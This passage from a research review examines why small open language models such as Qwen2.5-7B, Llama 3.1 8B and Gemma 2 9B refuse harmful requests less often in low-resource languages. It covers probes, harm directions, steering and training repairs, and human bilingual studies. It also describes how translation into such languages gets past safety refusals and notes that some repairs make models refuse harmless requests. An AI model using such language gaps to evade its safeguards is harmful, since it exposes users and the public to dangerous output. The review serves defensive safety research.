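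This makes poor translation less likely to be the whole explanation, but chrF isn't well suited to the task. In a look-alike, a single word may make the difference between harmful and harmless. A translator that drops the word "balloon" can make a party question alarming while changing few of the letters. Two languages could have equal chrF scores even if one translation lost many more of these words. Native speakers would have to check the prompts to rule this out.

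The number of tokens per English word may matter too. Languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger drops, but Hindi was an exception. In Qwen, Hindi needed 5.34 tokens per word, slightly more than Amharic's 5.16, but its drop was only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. When Balani and Panda controlled for both chrF and tokens per word, resource tier no longer reliably predicted the drop, and tokens per word didn't either. Nine languages, only three of them low-resource, are too few to separate these influences.

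### What changed between the two tests

It is also unclear which prompts in the hard set were harmful. Balani and Panda describe the 200 "harmful" prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, and the 250 harmless prompts as the remaining safe ones. If so, both halves would be safe and the test would not measure recognition of harm. The description is probably a mistake, because *XSTest* consists of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones written as contrasts, which matches the sizes of the two halves. Only the prompt labels in their data could show whether the 200 prompts were unsafe.

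A more serious problem is that the two tests also use harmful prompts from different sources and probes at different layers. Balani and Panda probed Qwen at layer 13 of 28 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one, because those layers worked best in English. Late layers tend to group text by language again, so an English probe might transfer less well at layer 23 regardless of the prompts. Testing both sets at both layers would show how much of the drop comes from the change of layer.

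The choice of layer also affects what the probe measures. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that the features that best predicted a harmful reply from Qwen peaked at layer 21 for English and layer 23 for German. Balani and Panda say their probe targets harmfulness rather than refusal, but they read the last token of the whole prompt, where the hidden state may already reflect the decision to refuse. In English, the probe may have learned to detect that Qwen was about to refuse. If so, it would fail in Amharic simply because Qwen refuses harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate in that language.

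Balani and Panda's results can't establish their conclusion that the representation of harm itself degrades, because they never trained a probe on the low-resource languages. An English probe would fail in the same way if Amharic prompts carried a clear harm signal in another direction. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes on each language, which worked well in Swahili's tier but performed close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Models therefore seem to hold information about intent in Swahili, and an English probe picks up only part of it. They may hold little such information in the languages with the least text.

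This limits what the weak-signal explanation can explain. The direction that Aziz and colleagues found can indicate that a Swahili request concerns a dangerous topic, but the signal is often too weak to trigger refusal. Most of the harmful requests in PolyRefuse are blunt enough for this signal to matter. However, detecting a dangerous topic doesn't imply that the model has judged what the user intends to do.

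### Do harmful and harmless prompts overlap?

Another explanation is that the model never clearly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusal gap to this overlap, while Aziz and colleagues argue that the two kinds remain distinguishable but score too low. The two accounts differ partly in degree, since a smaller gap between the average scores produces both lower harmful scores and more overlap. They also differ on whether a new threshold would be enough to close the refusal gap.

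Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, measured overlap in seven models using toxic and non-toxic sentences in English, German, Hindi and Chinese. They reduced the hidden states from the final layer to their ten main dimensions of variation, then calculated the Bhattacharyya distance between the two groups. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For two bell curves of equal width, it is

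distance = (gap between averages)² / (8 × variance)

In the invented example, the distance is 36 / 8 = 4.5 in English and 16 / 8 = 2 in the low-resource language. The distance between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes is only 0.125.

In the finished models, toxic and non-toxic sentences were further apart in English than in any of the other languages. If overlap caused the refusal gap, models should also refuse least often in the languages where the distance is smallest. The table gives Verma and Bharadwaj's distance, followed by the share of harmful requests that the same model refused in Aziz and colleagues' tests:

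| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.964 / 92.7% | 0.837 / 89.5% | 0.605 / 97.9% |
| German | 0.210 / 81.3% | 0.077 / 87.2% | 0.198 / 95.5% |
| Hindi | 0.372 / 67.0% | 0.175 / 66.3% | 0.152 / 92.7% |
| Chinese | 0.016 / 82.0% | 0.023 / 81.3% | 0.018 / 92.1% |

Outside English, how well a model separates harmful from harmless sentences barely corresponds to how often it refuses harmful requests. The two groups of sentences overlap almost completely in Chinese, even in Qwen, yet the models refuse harmful requests about as often in Chinese as in German. Llama and Qwen separate the groups better in Hindi than in German or Chinese, but refuse least often in Hindi.

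This is weak evidence against a simple overlap explanation. Toxic sentences are mostly insults and abuse, not requests for help with a crime. Each language also had its own set of sentences, so the Chinese ones may just have been harder to classify. None of these languages is low-resource.

Verma and Bharadwaj also compared six of the seven models with their versions from before training on human preferences. In Llama 3.1, this training increased the distance in English from 0.111 to 0.964 but reduced it in Hindi from 0.540 to 0.372. Gemma 2 showed the same pattern, but in Qwen the distance rose in both languages. The earlier versions of Llama and Gemma separated toxic sentences better in Hindi than in English, so poor Hindi comprehension alone can't explain the overlap in the finished models.

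Their second test used something like hard negatives, pairing toxic sentences with lightly edited harmless versions that often differed by only a word or two. Plots for Llama 2 still showed some separation between toxic and harmless sentences in English, but no clear separation in Hindi. Balani and Panda found a much smaller loss in Hindi with newer models, so Llama 2's difficulty may partly be due to its age.

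*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, provides more direct evidence for overlap. It measures how far harmful prompts lie from the region that harmless prompts occupy. The more this margin shrank relative to English, the more often attacks produced unsafe answers. The paper attributes the failures in low-resource languages to this lack of separation.

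That correlation would also appear if the signal were merely weak. In the invented example, the gap shrinks from 6 to 4 and most refusals disappear, even though the AUROC is still 0.998. A shrinking margin therefore predicts more unsafe answers whether or not the two groups have begun to overlap much. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to compare languages with equal margins but different average scores.

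### The Yoruba exception

Yoruba comes close to such a comparison. Wang and colleagues calculated silhouette scores for harmful and harmless prompts, which are higher when the two groups are tight and distinct. Llama's score was higher for Yoruba (0.317) than for German (0.218), but it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen's score was also higher for Yoruba (0.288) than for German (0.241), and it complied with 74.0% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 13.5% in German. Gemma was the only model with a lower score for Yoruba (0.230) than for German (0.288), yet it complied with harmful Yoruba requests less often than the other two models did.

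Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group but are poorly separated from the harmless ones. The silhouette score can hide this because it depends only on the ratio between distances. Suppose the harmful prompts in one language are 1 unit apart on average and 2 units from the harmless ones. Their score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. In another language, they are 3 units apart and 5 units from the harmless ones, which gives (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4. The second language has the lower score even though its two groups are further apart.

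A model that refuses only above a fixed threshold would need the larger distance. Harmful and harmless prompts in Yoruba could therefore form two distinct groups that are both too low on the harm direction to trigger refusal, as the weak-signal explanation predicts. That pattern fits the Yoruba results in Llama and Qwen better than heavy overlap between the groups does. But a silhouette score uses every dimension of the hidden state, so the groups may differ in a way that has little to do with harm. The harmless prompts were again everyday instructions, and a difference in topic would be enough to separate them from the harmful ones.

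Even where a distinct signal exists, strengthening it may not help if it doesn't match the signal in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tried amplifying the neurons linked to safety in each language. This reduced harmful answers in languages that already shared many safety neurons with English, but in languages that relied on different ones, it mostly amplified the mismatched pattern.

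## What do successful repairs show about where the failure lies?

Small open models can refuse far more harmful requests in low-resource languages without learning anything more about those languages. These repairs detect harm in a model's hidden states and make the model act on what they detect, so the model must already have had much of the information it needed. The location of the failure is clearest in Gemma 2 9B, which refuses almost every harmful request once its harm signal is strong enough. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B still answer many harmful requests with a stronger signal, so a weak signal can't be their only problem.

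### What a repair can prove

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, and researchers then adjust it using only English examples. If it now refuses that request but still helps with harmless ones in Swahili, it must already have had some way to tell them apart, because it couldn't have learned Swahili from the English examples.

The condition about harmless requests is essential because a model that refuses everything also refuses harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues tested AdaSteer, an earlier method that adjusts hidden states, and it raised Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests in Amharic from 4.4% to 71.9%. This is not evidence that Qwen recognised harm in Amharic, because the refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 5.4% to 81.6%.

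The effect of adding the harm direction to every prompt is similarly hard to interpret. When Ivanova added the English direction to Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding such a direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, and Ivanova doesn't report how often Qwen did so. The result shows that Qwen can be made to refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, though less reliably than in Belarusian, without showing that it recognised the harm.

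Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, set a minimum harm score using a direction v calculated from English prompts. For a hidden state h and a minimum score α, the new state is

h + max(0, α − h · v) × v

Any score below α rises to α, and other scores stay the same. In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, the translated harmful prompt scored 3.6 and the harmless one 0.4. With a minimum of 5, both would score 5 and exceed the refusal threshold of 4. The model could then no longer use the harm score to refuse only the harmful prompt.

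In Llama 3 8B, this change raised refusals of harmful requests by 80 to 82 percentage points in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, but the model then also refused at least 98% of harmless requests. After the change, Qwen2.5-7B refused 55% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones in Hausa. In Igala, it refused 51% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones, which looks like a successful repair. But when Faruna read a sample of the replies, most of the "refusals" from models of this size were statements that the model was unsure of the language. Most refusals from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B were genuine, but Faruna did not measure how often it refused harmless requests.

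### Strengthening the signal selectively

Aziz and colleagues add the harm direction only when a classifier detects harm, so that they don't force the model to refuse other prompts. They calculate a harm direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and reduce each prompt's hidden state to ten numbers that describe its position in the space those directions span. A simple classifier learns how to weight the ten numbers from prompts in these languages. In one version, it also learns from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.

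If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the repair adds the pooled harm direction to the model's hidden state at one middle layer. If the classifier labels the prompt harmless, the repair removes the hidden state's component along that direction. The model's weights stay the same.

The repair uses the same strength for every language, based on harm scores in the high-resource ones:

strength = upper quartile of harmful scores − lower quartile of harmless scores

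In the previous section's invented example, English harmful prompts average 6 and harmless ones 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The upper quartile of the harmful scores is about 6.67 and the lower quartile of the harmless scores is about −0.67, so the strength, which is the difference between them, is about 7.3. A harmful prompt in the low-resource language that scored 2.5 would rise to about 9.8, far above the refusal threshold of 3.

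The table shows average refusal selectivity, in percentage points, across the six low-resource languages:

| Model | No repair | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 32 target-language examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The repair therefore made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more likely to refuse.

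The middle column is the cleanest test because that version of the repair was trained without any text in the low-resource languages. That version accounts for most of the total gain in Qwen and Gemma, so their hidden states in these languages must share enough of the high-resource pattern of harm for the classifier to detect it. This is evidence against a complete comprehension or mapping failure in either model.

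Qwen improved even in languages where it had barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Its selectivity rose from −1.0 to 17.1 points in Amharic and from 3.7 to 39.2 in Yoruba, although the repair used no examples in those languages. Poor comprehension therefore can't fully explain its original failures. It probably still explains a large part of them in Amharic, where Qwen refused only 23.3% of harmful requests after the repair.

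These gains are also hard to reconcile with Oppong and colleagues' finding that Qwen retained almost none of the English harm signal in Swahili. A classifier trained only on high-resource languages raised Qwen's selectivity in Swahili from 13.9 to 46.0 points, but it should have been of little use if the signal were nearly absent for PolyRefuse prompts. The classifier used ten directions rather than one, which may have helped, but the gain makes it more likely that the unmatched safe prompts in the earlier study hid a shared signal.

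Llama became less selective until the classifier also received target-language examples. Sixty-four prompts are too few to teach a model a language, so Llama's hidden states probably already contained the information, but the classifier couldn't detect it reliably using the high-resource pattern alone. The harm scores may have shifted, as the weak-signal explanation suggests, or Llama may represent harm partly along other directions, which would be a partial mapping failure. The improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because the examples could have changed both the classifier's weights and its cut-off.

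### Why models still answer some requests

Some harmful requests still got through, either because the classifier missed the harm or because the model didn't refuse even after the repair added the harm direction. Aziz and colleagues counted both kinds of failure for the version with target-language examples. The table gives percentages of all harmful prompts in the six languages:

| Model | Detected and refused | Detected but not refused | Missed but refused anyway | Missed and not refused |
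|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 26.2 | 6.3 | 25.9 |

When the classifier detected harm, Gemma refused more than 99% of the time. Classifier errors accounted for 93.7% of its remaining failures. This strongly supports the weak-signal explanation in Gemma, because a stronger signal was nearly always enough to produce a refusal.

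Qwen refused only about 70% of the prompts in which the classifier detected harm, and Llama about 61%. The repair had already added the direction in 67.8% of Qwen's remaining failures and 50.3% of Llama's. These failures look more like action failures, since the added direction should have lifted most of the prompts well into the range where the models refuse in English.

Two other explanations are possible. Qwen needed a stronger push to reach its highest refusal rate in lower-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so a single strength may not have suited every language. The models may also have been unable to write a clear refusal. In Amharic, the classifier detected harm in 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused fewer than half of those. The judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, so some of these failures could be due to Qwen's poor Amharic.

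The cause also varies by language within the same model. In Burmese, classifier errors made up 89% of Qwen's remaining failures, compared with 29% in Swahili. Strengthening the signal further might therefore help Qwen in Swahili, but in Burmese the repair would first need a better way to detect harm.

### Safety training on shared meaning

Safety training in one language can carry over to others without a separate repair for each. In 2024, Li, Yong and Bach found that training models on English examples to avoid toxic text also made them less toxic in other languages. The effect was larger in languages that the models aligned more closely with English. Avoiding toxic text is a different task from refusing harmful requests, but later results for refusals also varied by language.

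Yang and colleagues used six existing methods to give models safety training in English, Chinese and Korean, then tested the models in ten languages. Most of the methods teach a model to prefer good answers over bad ones. On MultiJail, they reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers in Bengali from 27% to between 11% and 19%. In Swahili, the rate was 56% before training and between 44% and 57% after. The methods worked better in Swahili on Llama 3.1 8B, reducing its rate from 46% to between 19% and 38%.

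Their own method, LASA, connects refusal to the semantic bottleneck, the middle layer where the model groups text most strongly by meaning rather than language. They first train a small classifier to detect harm from that layer, using the same three languages. They then train the model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier detects harm, the model receives a written note that the request is harmful and that it should refuse in the user's language.

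With this method, the rate of harmful answers in Swahili fell to 13% in Qwen and 8% in Llama. The Swahili rate also fell on a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 86% to 25% in Qwen and from 58% to 16% in Llama.

The extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Averaged over the two tests, Qwen gave harmful answers to 59% of the Swahili requests after ordinary training on example answers, but to only 15.5% when the same kind of training included the classifier. The choice of layer also mattered. When Yang and colleagues moved Llama's classifier from the bottleneck to the final layer, harmful answers across the ten languages rose from an average of 2.8% to 8.0%, which was worse than the 4.4% from the best ordinary method.

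These results suggest that Swahili and English requests activate a shared representation of harm, but that ordinary safety training does not reliably connect this representation to refusal, which would be a form of mapping failure. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama, because ordinary training already helped Llama considerably in Swahili.

However, LASA can't distinguish this failure from a weak signal or a failure to act, because it bypasses the model's usual route to refusal. The written note would help whether the model's own signal was too weak or the model failed to act on it. LASA is more informative about comprehension, because the classifier learned nothing from Swahili text and could detect harm there only if the model had already extracted much of the meaning.

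Yang and colleagues checked for side effects with general tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, but didn't count refusals of harmless requests. Average scores rose slightly in both models, in English and in other languages. A model that had started refusing most requests would have scored much worse, so the repair probably didn't cause widespread refusals. But these tests don't show how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

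### Training on the target language

Other repairs use text in the target language, so they are weaker evidence about what the model already knew. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* introduces SMO, a training method. For each example, SMO compares how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts in English and in the target language, then uses the difference as a training signal. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, SMO cut the success rate of attacks in low-resource languages to near zero.

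SMO probably trains on target-language prompts, since comparing the same example in two languages would normally require a version in each. If so, the model could learn new words for crimes or weapons during training, and its later refusals might depend on them. The result shows that wider separation accompanies safer behaviour, but not that the model already had the information it needed before training.

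Several other methods raise the same problem:

- *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* changes a model's weights so that harmful prompts in low-resource languages produce internal patterns like those of prompts the model refuses in high-resource ones. It uses harmless prompts to limit side effects.
- *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* trains models to represent translations of a prompt along similar directions. It needs prompts in each target language, but no example answers.
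- *MPO* (2025) uses how strongly a model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones in English as a guide for training it in other languages.

Yang and colleagues included MPO among their six existing methods, but trained it without any Swahili text. After this training, Qwen still gave harmful answers to 46% of the Swahili requests, which is within the range of the other five methods. MPO may therefore depend on training in the target language, but confirming this would require a direct comparison of MPO trained with and without Swahili.

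### The untested look-alikes

Aziz and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did not test their repairs against hard negatives (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues measured selectivity with everyday harmless instructions, so a repaired model might still refuse a request in Swahili for advice on keeping rat poison away from children.

Such mistakes seem likely. The harmless prompts that the repair made models refuse were closer to the classifier's cut-off than those the models still answered, and look-alikes would probably be close to it too.

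The same team's test on IndoSafety, the benchmark of Indonesian harms, doesn't settle the matter, because it contains only harmful prompts and so can't show whether the classifier tells them apart from harmless ones. The repair raised the refusal rate from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. But adding the direction to every prompt, without using the classifier, produced slightly more refusals than the repair did in all three models.

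Ifebi and colleagues didn't test a repair, but they conclude from their matched prompts that any repair for the lowest-resource languages has to improve how well the model detects harm. Strengthening the refusal signal can't make a model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones if it doesn't already do so.

Swahili may be easier to repair, because probes trained on matched prompts in its tier could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Researchers could calibrate the classifier from Aziz and colleagues on a few matched Swahili pairs, then test the repaired model on new pairs. If the model refused the harmful requests and answered their harmless counterparts, that would be much better evidence that it already had information about the user's intent.

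## Do people react less strongly to words and threats in a second language?

People who learned a second language (L2) in class, after early childhood, often react less strongly to swear words, scoldings and threats in it than in their first language (L1). Their physical reactions can be weaker even when they understand the words. But the effect is modest in better-controlled experiments, and some studies have found no difference or the reverse. People who grew up using both languages often react similarly in both.

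### What the measures can show

Researchers measure people's reactions to words through indirect signs such as skin conductance, because they can't read a harm score from a person as they can from a model's hidden state. *Affective processing in bilingual speakers* (Pavlenko, 2012) explains that threatening or personally relevant words raise adrenaline, which makes the skin sweat and conduct electricity better. Electrodes on the fingertips detect the response about 1 to 1.5 seconds after the word. Effort and anxiety can also raise skin conductance, and responses shrink as people get used to the test.

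Pupils widen with strong emotion, but also with mental effort. *Pupillary responses to affective words in bilinguals' first versus second language* (Toivo and Scheepers, 2019) describes earlier work in which pupils widened about as much for pleasant sounds, such as laughter, as for the sound of a couple fighting. Pupil size therefore reflects arousal and doesn't show whether a person recognised harm.

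Event-related potentials are small voltage changes at the scalp, averaged over many words. They show when the brain responds, to within a few thousandths of a second. Three of them matter here:

- The P200, a positive wave about 200 milliseconds after a word appears, is an early sign of attention to emotional content.
- The N400, a negative wave at about 400 milliseconds, mainly reflects how hard it is to retrieve a word's meaning.
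- The late positive component (LPC) follows at roughly 500 to 800 milliseconds and tends to be larger for emotional words.

Researchers also ask people how emotional a word or sentence is. People can answer because they know what it means, without feeling anything at that moment.

### Swear words and scoldings

In the founding experiment, published in 2003, Harris, Ayçiçeği and Gleason recruited 32 native Turkish speakers who had started learning English after age 12 and had lived in the United States for four years on average. Participants read or heard items in both languages and rated how pleasant each was, while electrodes recorded their skin conductance. The items included neutral, positive, negative and taboo words, and childhood reprimands such as "Shame on you!".

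Taboo words and reprimands produced larger responses in Turkish than in English, especially when participants heard them. The gap was widest for reprimands. According to Pavlenko, several participants said afterwards that they could hear in their minds Turkish relatives scolding them.

Unfamiliar English words probably don't explain the result. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* notes that the participants knew the words in both languages and that familiarity had no effect on their responses. But the words weren't perfectly matched. For example, the paper treats "oral sex" and the Turkish word for masturbation as equivalent. Even accurate translations can differ in how common or abstract they are, and *Reduced emotional resonance in bilinguals' L2* (Toivo, 2020) argues against relying on translations.

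*Emotion and lying in a non-native language* (2009), by Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn, repeated the experiment with 70 students in Turkey, without the taboo words. Emotional phrases again produced smaller responses in English than in Turkish, and the difference was largest for reprimands. This makes it unlikely that homesickness, or the novelty of hearing Turkish in an American laboratory, caused the original result.

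In both experiments, however, Turkish was the first language and English the second. Pavlenko points out that people who speak only English show no heightened response to reprimands, perhaps because scoldings are milder in English-speaking families. Some of the difference may therefore come from how Turkish parents scold their children.

Studies of other languages gave less consistent results. Harris tested 36 Spanish–English bilinguals in 2004, and their largest responses were to taboo words in English, their L2. In a 2011 study of 64 Mandarin–English bilinguals, reprimands produced similar responses in both languages, and responses to insults such as "Get lost" did not differ significantly. Some of those participants had learned English from birth, so the study may have missed a difference among late learners. Still, it doesn't support the idea that insults in particular hurt less in an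 L2.

### How effort can look like emotion

Poor comprehension can look like a weak emotional reaction. Readers who miss the meaning of a threat in their second language won't react to it, and those who work it out slowly may react after the researchers have stopped measuring. The effort of reading in a second language can also hide a weak emotional reaction, because effort widens the pupils and makes people sweat, as emotion does.

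In the second experiment in *Emotion and lying in a non-native language*, anxiety probably masked a weaker emotional response to English. Forty-five Turkish students read true and false statements aloud in Turkish and English. Their skin responses were larger in English, but they rated their Turkish lies as more strongly felt. Pavlenko attributes the larger English responses to anxiety about performing in a weaker language.

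Experiments usually account for the extra effort of reading a second language by subtracting the response to neutral words in that language from the response to emotional words or threats. If the effort is the same for every word, subtraction removes its effect. Comparing a language model's internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts is similar. Subtraction doesn't correct for misunderstood words, so a good experiment also has to check comprehension.

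In a 2012 experiment by Colbeck and Bowers, which Pavlenko reviews, participants watched a rapid stream of words and had to report the one that named a colour. When a taboo word came before it, native English speakers made errors 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Chinese speakers using English. Among participants who could define all the taboo words, the rates were 13.0% and 6.7%, so the Chinese speakers were less distracted even by words they understood.

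In 2011, Eilola and Havelka asked 32 native English speakers and 31 Greek speakers to name the colours in which English words appeared. Negative and taboo words interfered with the task to a similar degree in both groups, so the Greek speakers evidently registered their meaning. But only the native speakers had raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal, after those words.

Pupil responses can also differ between languages even when ratings are the same. *What do your eyes reveal about your foreign language?* (2017), by Iacozza, Costa and Duñabeitia, had Spanish speakers read sentences in Spanish or English. Some contained emotional phrases such as "hostile terrorist", and others had neutral phrases such as "civil receptionist" in the same positions. Readers rated the emotional sentences as more emotional than the neutral ones by the same margin in both languages, but the difference in pupil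 size was smaller in English.

Toivo and Scheepers ran a more tightly controlled test with single words. They recruited 32 Finnish speakers, 32 German speakers and 32 people who spoke only English. The Finnish and German speakers used English regularly and had started learning it at about age eight or nine. In each language, participants saw 30 arousing words, such as "riot", and 30 calm ones, such as "swamp". They adjusted the analysis for the words' length, frequency, pleasantness and abstractness.

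In their first language, the bilinguals' pupils widened more for arousing words than for calm ones, but in English there was no detectable difference. People who spoke only English did show a difference for the same English words, so the words weren't too mild to produce one.

Participants said they had recognised about 98% of the words, so unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely explanation for the missing effect in the second language. Slow reading is also unlikely. In the first language, the effect appeared 0.6 to 0.9 seconds after the word, and recording continued until 1.9 seconds, so a second-language reaction would have had to come about a second late to go unnoticed. Both key comparisons only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.036 and p = 0.048), so the evidence is not overwhelming.

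Emotive wording may also influence decisions less in a second language. *I can't kill them, but I can throw them over the bridge* (Kyriakou and Mavrou, 2025) found this effect for moral dilemmas.

### Warnings of an electric shock

A warning tests recognition of harm more directly than a swear word does, because it is about something bad that may happen to the listener. García-Palacios, Costa and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of foreign language in fear acquisition*, told 54 Spanish students that they might receive one to three mild electric shocks, but only while a square of one colour (blue or yellow) was on the screen. Half the students received all their instructions in Spanish and half in English. During each ten-second trial, they counted down aloud from ten in the same language. Nobody received a shock, so any fear came from the warning alone.

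The table shows how much more the students' pupils and skin responded to the threatening colour than to the safe one. The figures are in percentage points of change from a baseline taken just before each trial:

| Measure | Spanish (L1) | English (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin conductance | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The warning worked in both languages, but its effect on the pupils was about half as large in English. The reduction in skin conductance was much smaller.

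Averaged over both colours, pupils widened about 2 points more in English, probably because counting in English took more effort. For the threatening colour alone, García-Palacios and colleagues found pupils about 1 point larger in English. Without the subtraction, the warning would have seemed more frightening in the second language.

Counting in English might distract people from the possible shock, which would reduce fear even if the English warning had the same emotional force. The statistical test also probably overstated the evidence for a difference between the languages, because it treated the roughly 10,500 one-second measurements almost as if they were independent, even though the comparison was between two groups of 27 people.

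In a later reanalysis of the data, the fear response faded by the end of the experiment in English, the second language, but stayed fairly steady in Spanish. This suggested that a second language might help people unlearn fear, which would be useful in treating anxiety. In *Languages and Psychotherapy*, Ortigosa-Beltrán, Duñabeitia and colleagues (2023) tested this by telling people that the danger had passed. This reduced fear equally well in both languages.

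### Words for right and wrong

*Language Nativeness Modulates Physiological Responses to Moral vs. Immoral Concepts* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest human test of recognising harm in single words. Gao and colleagues tested 31 native Chinese speakers at the University of Macau who had started learning English in class at about age seven and had an intermediate level. In each language, participants pressed a key to classify 46 moral words, such as "honesty", and 46 immoral words, such as "murder". The researchers recorded brain potentials, skin conductance, heart activity and pulse.

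Participants classified 96% of the words correctly overall and about 92.5% in English. They were faster in Chinese, and slower with immoral words than with moral ones. They made more mistakes on immoral words than on moral ones in English, but not in Chinese. The immoral English words were less familiar, which is a simpler explanation for this difference than weaker recognition of harm in the L2. Other students rated the familiarity of these words at 7.5 out of 9, compared with 8.4 for the moral English words and 9 for all the Chinese ones.

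The earliest brain response, the P200, averaged 1.30 microvolts for immoral words and 1.03 for moral ones, and this difference did not vary reliably with language. The participants' brains therefore seem to have distinguished immoral from moral words within about 200 milliseconds, even in English. However, a study of 31 people could easily miss a moderate difference between languages. The immoral English words were also rated as more arousing than the moral English ones (5.5 compared with 4.1), while the immoral and moral Chinese words were rated about equally. This could have hidden a weaker reaction in English.

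The N400 was larger in Chinese than in English, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a stronger emotional response in the first language. The evidence does not establish this, because the difference applied to moral and immoral words alike and there were no neutral words for comparison. The difference could just as well come from reading Chinese characters instead of English letters, or from knowing one language better. The LPC was larger in English, but only over the right side of the head. Gao and colleagues think this reflects more deliberate processing, but the evidence for that has the same limitations.

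The body measures add little. Heart readings were higher in English, perhaps because of anxiety. Skin conductance and pulse did not differ between the languages, but they also did not differ between moral and immoral words, such as "honesty" and "murder". The similar skin conductance in both languages is therefore not evidence that emotion was equally strong in both. A new word appeared every few seconds, so the slow skin responses to successive words may have overlapped.

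The experiment is therefore better evidence that people recognise immoral words in an L2 than that they feel less about them.

### Age, skill and where people learned the language

Late learners usually show the largest differences between their two languages. In Harris's 2004 study, 15 Spanish–English bilinguals who had started learning English at an average age of 3.7 responded similarly in both languages. Another 21, who had started at an average age of 7.9, responded more strongly to reprimands in Spanish than in English. The late learners in the Turkish study showed an even larger gap.

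The age at which people learn a language can't be the only influence. Some participants in Harris (2003), *Psychophysiological Studies of Emotional Arousal to Bilingual Speakers' First and Second Languages*, had spoken Spanish or Mandarin from birth but rated their English as better. Their skin responses were similar in the two languages, so their greater skill in English seems to have offset learning it later. People's reports of their emotions only partly matched these measurements. Some Mandarin speakers were sure that English was their more emotional language, although their skin responded equally in both or more strongly in Mandarin.

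How people learned the language also seems to matter. A child who hears "Shame on you!" from an angry parent may come to associate the words with fear in a way that a student who learns them from a textbook does not. *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* (2022) summarises earlier skin-conductance studies that fit this idea. People who learned their second language in class typically responded more to emotional than to neutral language only in their first language. Those who learned it through everyday contact often showed no difference between languages.

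How often people use their L2 may affect how they react to its emotional words, even after childhood. In 2012, Degner, Doycheva and Wentura tested German and French speakers with a task in which an emotional word can speed up the response to a later word with a similar feeling. Only people who often used their L2 in daily life showed this effect in that language, whether it was French or German. Differences between the French and German words are unlikely to explain the result, because each language was the L1 for one group and the L2 for the other.

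Age, skill and setting are hard to separate because people who learn a language at home usually start earlier and speak it better. Sendek, Herzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Social acquisition context matters*, tried to avoid this problem by using two dialects of one language. They tested 23 American students, all native English speakers who had had little contact with British people. The students saw American and British taboo words, mixed with other words and made-up ones, and judged whether each was a real word. American taboo words produced a larger LPC than British ones, and the more taboo an American word was, the larger the LPC.

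Sendek and colleagues conclude that taboo words gain their force through social experience. But the study's design didn't fully remove differences in comprehension. In a separate survey, Americans rated their understanding of the British taboo words at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the American ones. The students may have reacted less to some British swear words because they weren't sure what the words meant.

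## Do people judge harm differently in a second language?

People are somewhat more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the dilemma in a second language, at least when they would have to use direct force. The effect is small on average and varies widely between studies. The largest experiments on whether people also judge wrongdoing less harshly in a second language found almost no difference.

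### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch dilemma, a runaway train is heading for five people, and the reader can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the reader has to push a man into the train's path to save the five. Most people would pull the switch but few would push the man, even though one person dies instead of five in both dilemmas. Psychologists call the switch dilemma impersonal and the footbridge dilemma personal, because pushing the man means using force on him directly.

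Researchers call sacrificing one person "utilitarian", after the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. They call refusing "deontological", after the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if they would save more lives. These labels describe people's answers, not their reasons, so someone who would sacrifice the one person because they care little about others also gives a utilitarian answer.

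For their first experiment, Costa and colleagues gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people, after excluding 41 who had not understood it. The table shows how many would push the man:

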